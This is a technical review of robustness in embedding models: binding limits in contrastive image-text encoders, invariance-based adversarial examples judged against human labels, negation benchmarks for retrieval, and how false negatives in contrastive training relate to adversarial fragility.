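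This result guarantees a positive margin, but the margin could be too small to be useful. Lo therefore also describes an explicit encoder. It multiplies an object's vector by a colour's vector, coordinate by coordinate, to get a vector for the coloured object, and then adds the vectors for all the coloured objects in a scene. For a scene of *k* objects, the binding margin is close to 2/*k*. In a simulation with 4,096 dimensions, it was 0.9995 for two objects, 0.4999 for four and 0.2493 for eight.

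That encoder's vector for "red car" is unrelated to its vector for "car", so it does not rank object names correctly for an image. Mixing in the object's own vector corrects the ranking but halves the binding margin to about 1/*k*. Within this family of encoders, ranking object names and binding attributes to objects trade off against each other because the vector has a fixed length.

Kang and colleagues and Lo do not formalize quite the same thing.

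| Requirement | Kang and colleagues | Lo |
|---|---|---|
| Names of objects present outrank absent ones | Yes | Yes |
| An object in different colours stays close to itself | Yes | No |
| Swapped pairings | The two images must have different embeddings | The image must prefer its own caption by a margin |
| Positions and negation | Yes | No |

Lo's theorem therefore does not refute the arguments about positions and negation. Lo also leaves open whether keeping colour variants close could conflict with ranking the object names for some numbers of objects, colours and dimensions. The five-direction example shows only that no conflict arises when there are enough dimensions. On pairing, Lo requires a margin where Kang and colleagues require only a difference, and still finds a solution. Kang and colleagues published at ICCV, a major computer vision conference, while Lo's paper is a single-author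 preprint. However, the proofs about pairing are short enough to check by hand, and Lo's account of pairing is the stronger of the two.

### A limit that depends on a neutral text

Lo's next theorem adds a requirement. Take a neutral text that lists the same things without pairing them, such as "a photo of a car and a dog, red and blue". Its embedding is the anchor. Let δ be a number such that both captions have a cosine of at least 1 − δ with the anchor. Then

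$$M \le \lVert E(c)-E(c')\rVert \le 2\sqrt{2\delta}$$

The proof uses the same tools as the Lipschitz bound. A cosine of at least 1 − δ puts each caption within √(2δ) of the anchor, so the two captions are at most 2√(2δ) apart. An image's cosine with one caption can therefore differ from its cosine with the other by at most 2√(2δ).

With δ = 0.005, both captions have a cosine of at least 0.995 with the neutral text, and the margin is at most 2√0.01 = 0.2. With δ = 0.02, the cosine is at least 0.98 and the margin at most 2√0.04 = 0.4. Making δ four times larger only doubles the maximum margin. Two captions on opposite sides of the neutral text come very close to this bound.

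The theorem limits *M* only when the swapped captions must also stay close to a text that leaves the pairing out. This is narrower than the trade-off Lo describes between separating swapped captions and keeping paraphrases close, because paraphrases of "a red car and a blue dog" can all share one embedding without limiting *M*, as the phrase-adding encoder shows. Closeness to a text without the pairing may well be useful in a search engine, because someone who types "car dog red blue" would probably accept either picture. In the phrase-adding example, where the captions have a cosine of 0, no text can have a cosine above 0.71 with both.

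### Where deployed models sit

To test whether this limit constrains current models, Lo measured the text encoders of 18 deployed models, including several versions of CLIP and Google's SigLIP. The test captions used ten objects and six colours, which give 675 combinations of two objects with two colours. For each combination, Lo measured the distance between the true and the swapped caption, computed the ceiling 2√(2δ) from the neutral text, and divided the distance by the ceiling.

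In every model, the distance between the two captions was between 24.8% and 34.9% of the ceiling. In CLIP ViT-B/32, a widely used version, the captions were 0.237 apart on average and the ceiling was 0.936. NegCLIP, which its developers had fine-tuned on swapped captions, had the highest percentage. These models are therefore below the geometric limit and could put the swapped captions about three to four times as far apart without moving either of them farther from the neutral text.

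The percentage depends on the neutral text chosen as the anchor. If the anchor were the point halfway between the two captions, every model would score almost 100%. Lo excludes that choice for this reason, but tests only one wording for the anchor, which begins with "a photo of" although the captions do not. Some of the measured distance may come from that phrase, which would raise the ceiling and make the models look farther from it. The finding also covers only colours on pairs of objects.

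A second measurement needs no anchor, because the distance between two captions caps the margin for any image. Pairs of captions that lie close together should therefore be hard to tell apart. Lo checked this with 14 of the models on 4,757 items from SugarCrepe, a benchmark in which a model must choose between a true caption and a slightly altered one. Accuracy rose steadily from 58% on the tenth of items with the closest captions to 93% on the tenth with the most distant ones. When the altered caption swapped two objects, the average distance was 0.27 and accuracy was 65%. When it replaced an object with a new one, the average distance was 0.49 and accuracy was 93%. A model's average distance did not predict how well it did compared with other models (correlation 0.07), since a model can spread all its captions widely without using the extra distance to get the pairing right.

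### Why training gives little reason to separate them

If geometry leaves room, the reason for the failure has to be somewhere else. Lo's explanation is that contrastive training hardly rewards success. Consider the contrastive loss with a single non-matching caption, and compare a model that distinguishes pairings with a word-blind copy of it. The copy gives all captions with the same words their average score. Lo proves that

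$$L_{\text{blind}} - L_{\text{model}} \le (\pi + \pi')\log 2 + e^{-(\Delta-2R)}$$

π is the share of training examples in which the non-matching caption is the swapped version of the right one, and π′ is the chance that a randomly drawn caption has the same words as the right one. Δ is the smallest margin by which the model scores the right caption above captions with different words, and *R* is the largest difference between its scores for captions with the same words. Both Δ and *R* use scores divided by the temperature, as in the loss.

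The log 2, about 0.69, is the loss from a blind guess between two captions, while a perfect model's loss would be almost zero. The blind copy incurs this loss only on examples where the words are identical. On the others it does nearly as well as the original, and the exponential term accounts for the difference in loss.

Suppose that one example in a thousand contains the swapped caption (π = 0.001), that accidental matches are negligible, and that Δ − 2*R* = 10. Getting the pairing right then lowers the loss by at most 0.00069 + 0.00005, or about 0.0007. Ordinary web data contain far fewer such examples. Even reversing every pairing adds only about π times the average margin to the loss, or 0.002 for a margin of 2.

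The theorem shows that limited capacity or early stopping can easily outweigh the small incentive to learn pairing, and that developers can raise this incentive by writing more swapped captions. It does not show that training will ignore pairing. Lo notes that a model with unlimited capacity would still learn it, because even a tiny incentive favors doing so, and leaves open which solution real training reaches. The theorem also covers one non-matching caption at a time, while real training compares each image with a whole batch.

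Another of Lo's theorems is about nested descriptions. For encoders that build a vector level by level, the margin shrinks by a constant factor with each level of nesting. With two parts per level, it goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. Lo notes that the version for a finite number of dimensions depends on an estimate that is outlined but not proved. The results on neutral texts and on training incentives do not use that estimate.

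### What a conclusion about attacks would need

These results don't involve an attacker, but the simplest way to add one gives an attack that exploits too little sensitivity. Suppose a medical site says "5 mg of drug A and 50 mg of drug B", and an attacker publishes a copy with the doses swapped. If the two embeddings are 0.24 apart, as in the colour captions for CLIP, their scores can differ by at most 0.24 for any query, and will differ by far less for most. The false page would rank close to the true one without any special optimization. The attacker only needs to be able to publish the page.

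We can't show that separating near-misses makes an encoder easier to attack without specifying what the attacker may change. Swapping two colours takes two word replacements, so by the earlier argument about chains of edits, at least one replacement must move the embedding by *M*/2 or more, which is at least 0.2 for a margin of 0.4. But that replacement also changes the text's meaning, so the embedding should move.

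The results above do not show that an encoder that reacts to pairing must also react to edits that preserve meaning. Lo's phrase-by-phrase encoder is a counterexample in a small setting with a complete list of phrases, because it separates swapped captions by a wide margin but gives the same vector when the phrases change order. Real text has no complete list of phrases, so a theorem of this kind might still hold there.

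To assess corpus poisoning, one would also need to know which embeddings an attacker can reach, especially whether a text that does not answer a query can have an embedding close to the query's. The requirements in both papers apply only to images and captions that describe something, so an encoder could satisfy all of them and still embed a string of jumbled tokens right next to a real query.

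## Experiments that compare robust models with human judgement

The theorems about binding assume a list of which inputs belong together and which do not. For real images and texts, people have to supply that list, and a robustness test that ignores human judgement can reward the wrong behaviour. Researchers first showed this with image classifiers, where each picture has one correct category. They later built a similar test for search, using pairs of documents that differ by a negation.

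### The labelling oracle

Tramèr and colleagues define a labelling oracle, *O*, that gives every possible input its true category, or a "garbage" label if the input shows nothing recognizable. For handwritten digits, the oracle is in practice a group of people looking at the image.

Let *x* be an image that a classifier *f* labels correctly, and let *x*\* be a changed version at a distance of at most ε. Then *x*\* is a sensitivity-based adversarial example if *f*(*x*\*) ≠ *f*(*x*). It is an invariance-based adversarial example if *f*(*x*\*) = *f*(*x*) while *O*(*x*\*) ≠ *O*(*x*), where *O* is the label people give, provided that people still recognize a category in *x*\*.

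The first condition leaves out the oracle and assumes that changes no larger than ε never alter the true category. Where that assumption fails, the standard robustness test counts a model's old answer as correct even though the picture now shows something else.

The idea of invariance-based examples comes from Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built an image classifier that can also run backwards. Its last layer contains 1,000 numbers that determine the category and many more that the classifier ignores. They combined the 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second photograph, yet the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first. They blamed the usual training loss, which does not push a network to use everything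 that distinguishes the categories. Lo later gave a similar account of contrastive training and pairing.

Jacobsen and colleagues put no limit on the size of the change in an invariance-based example. Tramèr and colleagues limit it to ε, because otherwise any ordinary mistake would count. For example, an image of an 8 that the model misclassifies as a 3 would be an invariance-based example for every correctly classified 3.

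### A distance that agrees with the oracle

A distance agrees with the oracle if, for every input *x*, every input of the same category is closer to *x* than any input of another category:

$$O(x_1)=O(x),\ O(x_2)\ne O(x)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{dist}(x,x_1)<\text{dist}(x,x_2)$$

Pixel distances fail this condition. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch edited to replace the bird with a pineapple. The edited image is at a distance of 19 from the original, yet random noise of the same size is invisible. A classifier whose output stays the same under every change of size 19 therefore gives both images the same label.

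Suppose that the nearest image of another category lies at distance 20 from *x*, while a harmless variation of *x* lies at distance 30. Training for robustness up to 15 leaves the harmless variation unprotected. Training up to 30 protects it, but also trains the model to give the image at 20 the same answer as *x*. Any radius that covers the harmless variation also covers the other image, which limits guarantees that rely on a single radius. A classifier that copied the oracle would get both images right, but robust training does not particularly encourage this.

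Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that agrees with the oracle is as hard as solving the classification task. Finding such a distance first and then training for robustness under it therefore doesn't make the problem easier.

The proof uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the category of the closest labelled example. Suppose a distance for handwritten digits agrees with the oracle, and the classifier has one labelled example of each digit. By the definition, a new image of a 7 is closer to the labelled 7 than to the other nine examples, because only the 7 shares its category. The same holds for every other digit, so the classifier classifies every image correctly.

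Conversely, a perfect classifier *f* gives a distance that agrees with the oracle, where dist(*x*, *x*′) is 0 if *f* puts both inputs in the same category and 1 otherwise. So such distances exist, but anyone who has one has already solved the task.

The lemma applies more directly to retrieval than to classification. A retrieval encoder outputs positions, and the distances between them determine the ranking, whereas an image classifier outputs a category and pixel distance only limits how much an attacker can change the image. If every query lies closer to its relevant documents than to all others, the ranking is perfect. Training a retriever is therefore an attempt to learn the distance that the lemma describes, and robustness to small edits does not make that easier. Koomullil's selective gap checks the same condition around one text at a time, with a limited list of edits.

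The right distance between two texts also depends on the task, as the sentences about toxic grapes showed. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) lists instructions for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, including one that asks for the sentiment of a film review and another that asks for the topic of a forum post. Instructions let one encoder produce different embeddings for different tasks, but somebody still has to decide what counts as similar for each task. In training, that decision comes from labelled pairs, and the labels are sometimes wrong, as false negatives show.

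### The experiment on handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested how often robust models disagree with people. They used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which models resisted fairly large changes. In some tests they limited how many pixels could change (ℓ<sub>0</sub>). In others they let every pixel change, but by no more than 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 (ℓ<sub>∞</sub>).

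The automatic method does not use the model under test. For an image of an 8, it slightly rotates, shifts, shears and resizes the training images of other digits, then finds the closest match, which might be a 3. Under the ℓ<sub>0</sub> limit, it groups the pixels that differ substantially into clusters and tries changing only some clusters, since removing a single stroke may be enough to turn the 8 into a 3. An image generator helps select the most convincing result. Successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. Under the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> limit, the method moves every pixel towards the 3 as far as the limit allows.

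They generated 100 examples automatically for each limit, and one researcher also altered 50 test images by hand. Forty people then each classified 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An example counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it chose the same new digit.

| Change to the image | Examples on which people switched to a new digit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A limited number of pixels, automatic | 55% |
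| Every pixel by up to 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

All evaluators agreed on the label for 98 of the 100 original digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. The last two rows show that the automatic method missed many possible changes, so its success rates understate the problem.

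The next step was to give the successful automatic examples to six models. The table shows how often each model gave the same answer as people. An asterisk marks changes that the defence does not claim to resist.

| Examples | No defence | ℓ<sub>0</sub> Sparse | Binary-ABS | ABS | Adversarial training, ℓ<sub>∞</sub> up to 0.3 | Adversarial training, ℓ<sub>2</sub> up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
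| Unmodified digits | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Limited number of pixels | 80% | 38% | 47% | 58% | 56%\* | 27%\* |
| Every pixel, up to 0.3 | 33% | 19%\* | 0% | 14% | 0% | 5%\* |
| Every pixel, up to 0.4 | 51% | 27%\* | 8% | 18% | 16%\* | 19%\* |

ℓ<sub>0</sub> Sparse, ABS and Binary-ABS are earlier defences of different designs, and ℓ<sub>2</sub> is ordinary straight-line distance between images. All the defended models agreed with people less often than the undefended one. The contrast with the standard test is sharpest at 0.3. There the ℓ<sub>∞</sub>-trained model kept the original label on 92% of attacked images and Binary-ABS on 77%, while the undefended model kept it on none. On the images whose digit had really changed, the first two agreed with people on 0% and the undefended model on 33%. These percentages come from only about 21 images, so small differences between columns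 mean little. The undefended model was also wrong on most of them, so defences made an existing weakness worse.

To isolate the effect of robust training, Tramèr and colleagues trained the same architecture with perturbation limits from 0 to 0.4. Models trained with larger limits agreed with people less often. This disagreement also appeared on changes larger than the training limit, where the models were no longer robust. A model trained at 0.2 resisted only 6% of ordinary attacks at 0.3, yet it agreed with people less often than an undefended model did on digits that had changed by 0.3 or more. Even models trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

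They also tested a model with a certificate, a mathematical proof that the model keeps the correct test label on at least 87% of test images after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On all 100 automatic examples at that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label, and people no longer see that digit in many of the images.

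This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that MNIST images of different digits lie at least 0.737 apart, far enough for a classifier to resist changes of 0.3. They measured distances only between images in the dataset. People can read many digits that the dataset does not contain, and some of those lie much closer to images of a different digit. The same could happen in search, where a collection without near-misses may look well separated until somebody adds one.

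### How a model learns to ignore what people see

Excessive invariance did not lower the models' accuracy on unmodified digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to overly robust features. These are patterns that predict the category in the dataset and survive large changes, but do not define the category for people. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well.

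They illustrate the mechanism with an artificial task in which the true category *z* is either −1 or +1. The first feature is *z*/2, so its sign gives the category. The second is +1 or −1 and equals *z* with a probability that depends on how carefully the data has been cleaned. It might match *z* 50.5% of the time in uncleaned data, which makes it almost useless, and 95% of the time in the cleaned dataset.

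A classifier that uses only the second feature is right on 95% of the cleaned data. That feature is 1 away from zero, so no change smaller than 1 can reverse its sign. But the first feature is only 0.5 from zero, so a change of 0.6 can reverse the true category without changing the classifier's answer. The classifier therefore scores 95% on the standard test under changes of up to 0.99, although an attacker could make it wrong every time.

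Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, largely the same group, gave a simpler example in an earlier paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019). A classifier that first rounds each pixel to black or white resists most small changes, because few of them push a pixel past the halfway point. But rounding can also make an image of a 1 identical to an image of a 4.

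Data augmentation, or training on altered copies that keep their label, partly helps. In the artificial task, randomizing the second feature would force the classifier to use the first. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues slightly rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training. The resulting models agreed with people more often, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than an undefended model. Augmentation also requires knowing in advance which variations are harmless.

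### What later studies found

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained a digit classifier on both kinds of adversarial example. Ten people labelled 500 automatically generated invariance-based examples for training, and the test used 100 handmade ones.

| Training | Unmodified digits | Sensitivity-based attack | Invariance-based examples |
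|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Sensitivity-based examples only | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both kinds at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

A model trained on both kinds scored ten points lower on one test and thirteen points higher on the other than a model trained on sensitivity-based examples alone. It still did worse on the invariance-based examples than a model with standard training. The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the standard model with the algorithm's own labels, its accuracy on unmodified digits fell to 7.9%. Training on both kinds together worked better than training on one after the other.

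MNIST is an unusually simple dataset, so results on photographs matter more. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its best model set a record by correctly classifying 73.71% of 10,000 test images after an attack that could change each pixel by at most 8/255 (about 0.031). Three people and GPT-4 then looked at the 2,629 images that the model got wrong. An image counted as valid if one person recognized the original class with high confidence or if any two of the four raters named it. By this rule, 727 images no longer fitted their label. In 39% of those, most people made the same mistake as the model.

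Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human accuracy at about 90%, assuming that people would have classified all the other attacked images correctly. Their projections for larger models and datasets level off at about the same value. Without the 727 images, the model's score rises to 79.49%. The estimate is rough because the three people were members of the research team, but it applies to the attack limit researchers commonly use on this dataset. It suggests that part of the remaining gap comes from a flaw in the test.

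Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether image changes that fool a model also fool people. They altered photographs using a standard network and robust, adversarially trained versions of it. People saw each altered image for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories. Changes designed with the standard network had almost no effect on people. Changes of the same size (an ℓ<sub>2</sub> distance of 30) designed with a robust network led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular new category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

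Here, unlike on MNIST, adversarial training brought the model closer to people. The training limit was 3, a tenth of the size of the changes that disrupted human answers. It still took changes about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as to disrupt the model's, so the robust network had not yet become too invariant. On MNIST, the training limits were large enough to include other digits. Moderate robust training can therefore remove reactions that people do not share, while too large a limit removes ones they do. The MNIST models trained with limits below 0.1 are evidence that this harm can also begin at small limits.

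Later definitions make the missing assumption explicit. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) divides changes within a limit by whether they alter the oracle's label. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts a change as adversarial only if the true label stays the same. Both definitions are sound, but applying them exactly requires the oracle, which is the same difficulty as in the lemma.

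### Documents that differ by a negation

For text, negation provides the clearest examples of small edits that change meaning. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) is a test built from 2,556 pairs of paragraphs, most of which differ by about five to ten words in a hundred. The pairs come from a dataset in which people rewrote paragraphs to undo a negation or change what it applies to. Paid workers then wrote two queries for each pair, each answerable from only one of the paragraphs. The workers could not use any word that appeared in only one of the paragraphs, so word matching gives almost no help.

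In one pair, the first paragraph says that steel alloys replaced nickel in coins except in the United States and Canada. The second says that steel alloys replaced nickel in those two countries too. One query asks which countries did not make the change, and the other asks which did.

A model has to rank the right paragraph first for both queries, or the pair counts as wrong. Random guessing succeeds half the time on each query, so it gets both right ½ × ½ = 25% of the time. A model that ignores the negation does worse than that, because it tends to prefer the same paragraph both times. Suppose that a model gives these similarities:

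| | Paragraph 1 | Paragraph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Query 2 | 0.81 | 0.805 |

It puts paragraph 1 first for both queries, so it is right on half the queries and scores zero on the pair. For an encoder, write Δ = *E*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) − *E*(*d*<sub>2</sub>). Success requires

$$E(q_1)\cdot\Delta>0 \quad\text{and}\quad E(q_2)\cdot\Delta<0$$

The two queries must therefore lie on opposite sides of the plane perpendicular to Δ, the difference between the paragraph embeddings. Weller and colleagues found that the two paragraphs have nearly identical embeddings, which makes Δ short. But lengthening Δ without changing its direction would leave the score unchanged. The encoder also has to separate the queries along Δ.

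In the original NevIR test, no encoder that gives each text a single vector scored above 12%. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) obtained almost the same scores for the old models and added newer ones.

| System | How it compares texts | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | 25% |
| DPR (the system of Karpukhin and colleagues) | One vector per text | 6.5% |
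| all-mpnet-base-v2 | One vector per text | 8.1% |
| RepLlama | One vector per text | 13.0% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | One vector per text | 19.0% |
| text-embedding-3-large | One vector per text | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | One vector per text | 39.0% |
| ColBERTv1 | One vector per token | 19.8% |
| MonoT5-3B | Reads query and document together | 50.6% |
| jina-reranker-v2-base-multilingual | Reads query and document together | 65.2% |
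| GPT-4o | Reads query and both documents together | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | Reads query and both documents together | 77.3% |

GritLM was the only single-vector encoder that beat random guessing. It was trained to generate text as well as to produce embeddings. It uses a language model of the same size as several encoders that scored below 20%, so size does not explain its lead, and Van den Elsen and colleagues could not identify the cause. The best scores came from language models used as re-rankers, which read the query and both documents together.

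These encoders had no adversarial training, so ordinary training is enough to make an encoder nearly insensitive to negation. Weller and colleagues point out that the usual training data for search contain little negation. The scores do not show whether training a text encoder to resist attacks would make this insensitivity worse, as robust training did for digits.

Single vectors appear to contain more information about negation than their rankings use. *NSFL* (2026) corrects the score for a negated query by doubling it and subtracting the score for the same query without the negation. In the example above, paragraph 1 gets 2 × 0.81 − 0.82 = 0.80 for query 2, and paragraph 2 gets 2 × 0.805 − 0.80 = 0.81, so the right paragraph comes first. The correction raised the share of correct pairs by 19 to 25 points without retraining, but the search system has to know that the query is negated and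 have the positive version available.

Retraining also helped a single-vector encoder, whose score rose from 11.1% to 50.1% after van den Elsen and colleagues trained it on NevIR's 948 training pairs. But its ordinary search results got worse, and it began to confuse well-known people with one another instead of matching names. The model with the best NevIR score had an MRR@10 of only 0.06 on ordinary search, where MRR@10 averages one divided by the position of the first relevant result in the top ten. Choosing the stopping point by both measures raised MRR@10 to 0.20 and lowered the NevIR score by about one point, so training for too long caused much of the damage.

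Training on NevIR did not improve the encoder's results on ExcluIR, a dataset of queries that exclude something, such as one for Dutch flowers other than tulips. Training on ExcluIR did not help on NevIR either. Of the four kinds of model tested, only the one that reads a query and a document together transferred what it had learned. The encoder probably learned the patterns of each dataset more than negation itself.

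### How far the negation scores can be trusted

Weller and colleagues tested human accuracy by asking three people to rank ten randomly chosen pairs. All three got every pair right, but the sample is small for a claim of 100% human accuracy. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) automatically sorted NevIR's 225 validation pairs and found no negation in 31 of them. In 79 pairs the negation applied to a whole sentence, in 54 it was a prefix such as "un-", and in 44 it was implicit. The models did best on whole-sentence negation, so a single score mixes several kinds of difficulty.

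Van den Elsen and colleagues raise two further objections to NevIR. It has no comparison task on similar texts without negation, so a low score could partly reflect unfamiliar material. It also has models rank only two paragraphs at a time, and its scores do not appear to track scores on ordinary ranking measures. A model could pass with a margin of 0.001 and still rank documents badly in a large collection.

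*Coverage Under Contradiction* (October 2026) tests retrieval over whole collections. The researchers used a language model to rewrite documents so that they contradict the originals, then added the rewritten versions to six collections. Subtopic recall, the share of the required points that the first 20 results cover, fell by 0.07 to 0.25 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a current encoder, and by 0.05 to 0.23 with BM25, which matches words. BM25 was usually somewhat less vulnerable.

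Part of the drop may come from the test itself, because the researchers also added the contradicting statements to the list of points that the results should cover. In NevIR, by contrast, the paragraph with the opposite meaning is always the wrong answer.

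## Training experiments that push different inputs further apart

The negation scores were measured on encoders with ordinary training. Training experiments can test causes more directly, because researchers change which inputs an encoder has to separate and then measure the effect on robustness or search. Contrastive training already pushes inputs apart, including many that belong together.

### Attraction and even spreading

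The limit that Wang and Isola derived for the contrastive loss shows why training can push apart inputs that belong together. With *N* for the number of non-matching examples, *x* and *y* for a matching pair and *x*⁻ for an input drawn at random from the data, the limit is

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}(L-\log N) = -\frac{1}{\tau}\operatorname*{avg}_{(x,y)}\big[E(x)\cdot E(y)\big] + \operatorname*{avg}_{x}\Big[\log \operatorname*{avg}_{x^-} e^{E(x^-)\cdot E(x)/\tau}\Big]$$

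The first term rewards placing the two inputs in a matching pair close together, and the second rewards spreading inputs evenly. The random input can be anything in the data, including something very similar to *x*, so the second term also rewards pushing apart inputs that people would group together.

Take four photographs, two of dogs and two of cats, with embeddings on a circle. One arrangement spaces them 90 degrees apart, with the two dogs next to each other. The other puts both dogs at one point and both cats at the opposite point. At τ = 1 the formula gives these values, where lower is better:

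| What counts as a match | Even spacing | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| An altered copy of the same photograph | −0.76 | −0.57 |
| The other photograph of the same animal | 0.24 | −0.57 |

In the first row, a photograph and its copy share a point in both arrangements, so only the second term differs and even spacing does better. In the second row, even spacing leaves matching photographs 90 degrees apart, and the clusters do better. The two rows use the same photographs and differ only in their labels.

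Wang and Isola point out that, on a finite dataset, no encoder can both give every altered copy of a photograph the same embedding and spread the embeddings perfectly evenly over a sphere, because there would be only as many distinct embeddings as photographs. In their experiments on images and text, closer matches and a more even spread were both associated with better results on later tasks. Training directly on measures of these two properties worked about as well as training with the contrastive loss, or better. An even spread is therefore generally useful because it preserves differences between inputs, but it may do harm when it separates inputs of the same kind.

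### From false negatives to fragile classes

Image models often train without labels. Methods such as SimCLR treat an altered copy of a photograph as its only match and every other photograph in the batch as a non-match. If several photographs in the batch show dogs, training pushes their embeddings apart. These photographs are called false negatives for one another because they are treated as non-matches even though they show the same kind of animal.

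Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, argue that training a model to push all photographs apart makes it easier to attack. With this training, the loss is lowest when the embeddings of individual photographs, rather than of classes, spread evenly over the sphere. Each class then covers a wide region with only a thin gap between it and its neighbours, so many photographs end up near a boundary, where a small change to the pixels can push them into another class.

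To test this, they trained the same type of network (ResNet50) in three ways on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. All models trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) with nearly the same image alterations. The results are averages over five runs. Ordinary supervised training uses the cross-entropy loss, which rewards the model for predicting the correct label. Supervised contrastive training uses the contrastive loss but treats all photographs with the same label as matches, which removes the false negatives.

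| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, FGSM at 8/255 | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack at 1/255 | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, cross-entropy | 95.4% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 74.9% | 13.6% |
| Supervised, contrastive | 95.5% | 38.8% | 24.3% | 76.3% | 11.9% |
| Self-supervised, contrastive | 92.7% | 26.8% | 13.7% | 68.9% | 8.7% |

FGSM changes every pixel once, by the full limit, in the direction that increases the model's error. AutoAttack combines four stronger attacks, which is why it does more damage with a limit of 1/255 than FGSM does with 8/255. The self-supervised model was the least accurate under every attack on both datasets, and its accuracy also fell by the largest proportion. (It starts lower, so the proportion is the fairer comparison.)

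Gupta and colleagues also divided the average distance between CIFAR-10 photographs of different classes by the average distance between photographs of the same class. The ratio was 1.98 for the supervised contrastive model and 1.19 for the self-supervised one. In the example with four photographs, even spacing gives a ratio of 1.21, and it grows without limit as the clusters tighten.

These two models differ both in whether they had labels and in how they spread the photographs, so the comparison alone cannot identify the cause. A stronger test removes false negatives without using labels. Gupta and colleagues did this by dropping from the non-matches any photograph whose similarity to the current one exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold at 0.99 at first, because similarities mean little early in training, and lowered it to 0.7.

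| Training on CIFAR-10 | No attack | FGSM at 16/255 | AutoAttack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 92.7% | 13.4% | 13.7% |
| Self-supervised, likely false negatives removed | 93.5% | 24.9% | 19.3% |
| Supervised contrastive | 95.5% | 31.8% | 24.3% |

By their calculation, the removal closed 68% of the gap in relative accuracy loss under FGSM and 58% under AutoAttack. Accuracy without an attack also rose slightly. The same change helped two methods that combine contrastive and adversarial training. With a limit of 8/255, it raised their accuracy under AutoAttack from 40.8% to 43.1% and from 39.8% to 41.3%, and both became more accurate on ordinary photographs.

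Removing false negatives improves robustness much less than adversarial training does. At 8/255, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of both a supervised model and the plain self-supervised model to 0.0%. False negatives may explain why some undefended models are more fragile than others, but not why undefended models are fragile.

### Gaps in the argument

The step from false negatives to an even spread rests on Wang and Isola's theorem and is the most secure. The step from an even spread to thin gaps is less rigorous. Gupta and colleagues divide the sphere's surface area among the classes and among the individual photographs, then treat the ratio of these areas as a ratio of distances. On a sphere with hundreds of dimensions, evenly spread points nearly all lie about the same distance apart, so a large ratio of areas can correspond to a ratio of distances barely above 1. The measured 1.19 supports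 the general idea, but the calculation doesn't predict that value.

Gupta and colleagues write that the last step, from thin gaps to fragility, follows "intuitively from the definition of adversarial examples", but this leaves out the Lipschitz constant. The safe radius is *m*/*L*, the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, so a model with half the margin is equally safe if its embeddings also move half as far when the pixels change. They measured distances between embeddings, but an attacker is limited by how much the pixels can change. Their supervised contrastive model also did worse than the cross-entropy model under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, although it has no false negatives, so something other than false negatives affects the result.

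Image models that train without negatives offer another test. BYOL and DINO train one copy of a network to match another's output and never push photographs apart. SwAV sorts photographs into groups of equal size, which forces an even spread. If the even spread causes fragility, SwAV should be fragile and the other two should not.

Gupta and colleagues tested this with published models trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy later tested most of the same methods in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) and reached a different conclusion. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each model lost.

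| Training | Pushes photographs apart | Gupta and colleagues, AutoAttack at 0.25/255 | Çağatan and colleagues, average over many attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | No | 79% (ResNet50), 42% (ViT) | 55% |
| SimCLR | Yes | 94% (ResNet50) | 53% |
| MoCoV3 | Yes | 64% (ViT) | 46% |
| SwAV | Through equal-sized groups | 86% (ResNet50) | 57% |
| BYOL | No | 77% (ResNet50) | 48% |
| DINO | No | 34% (ViT) | 55% |

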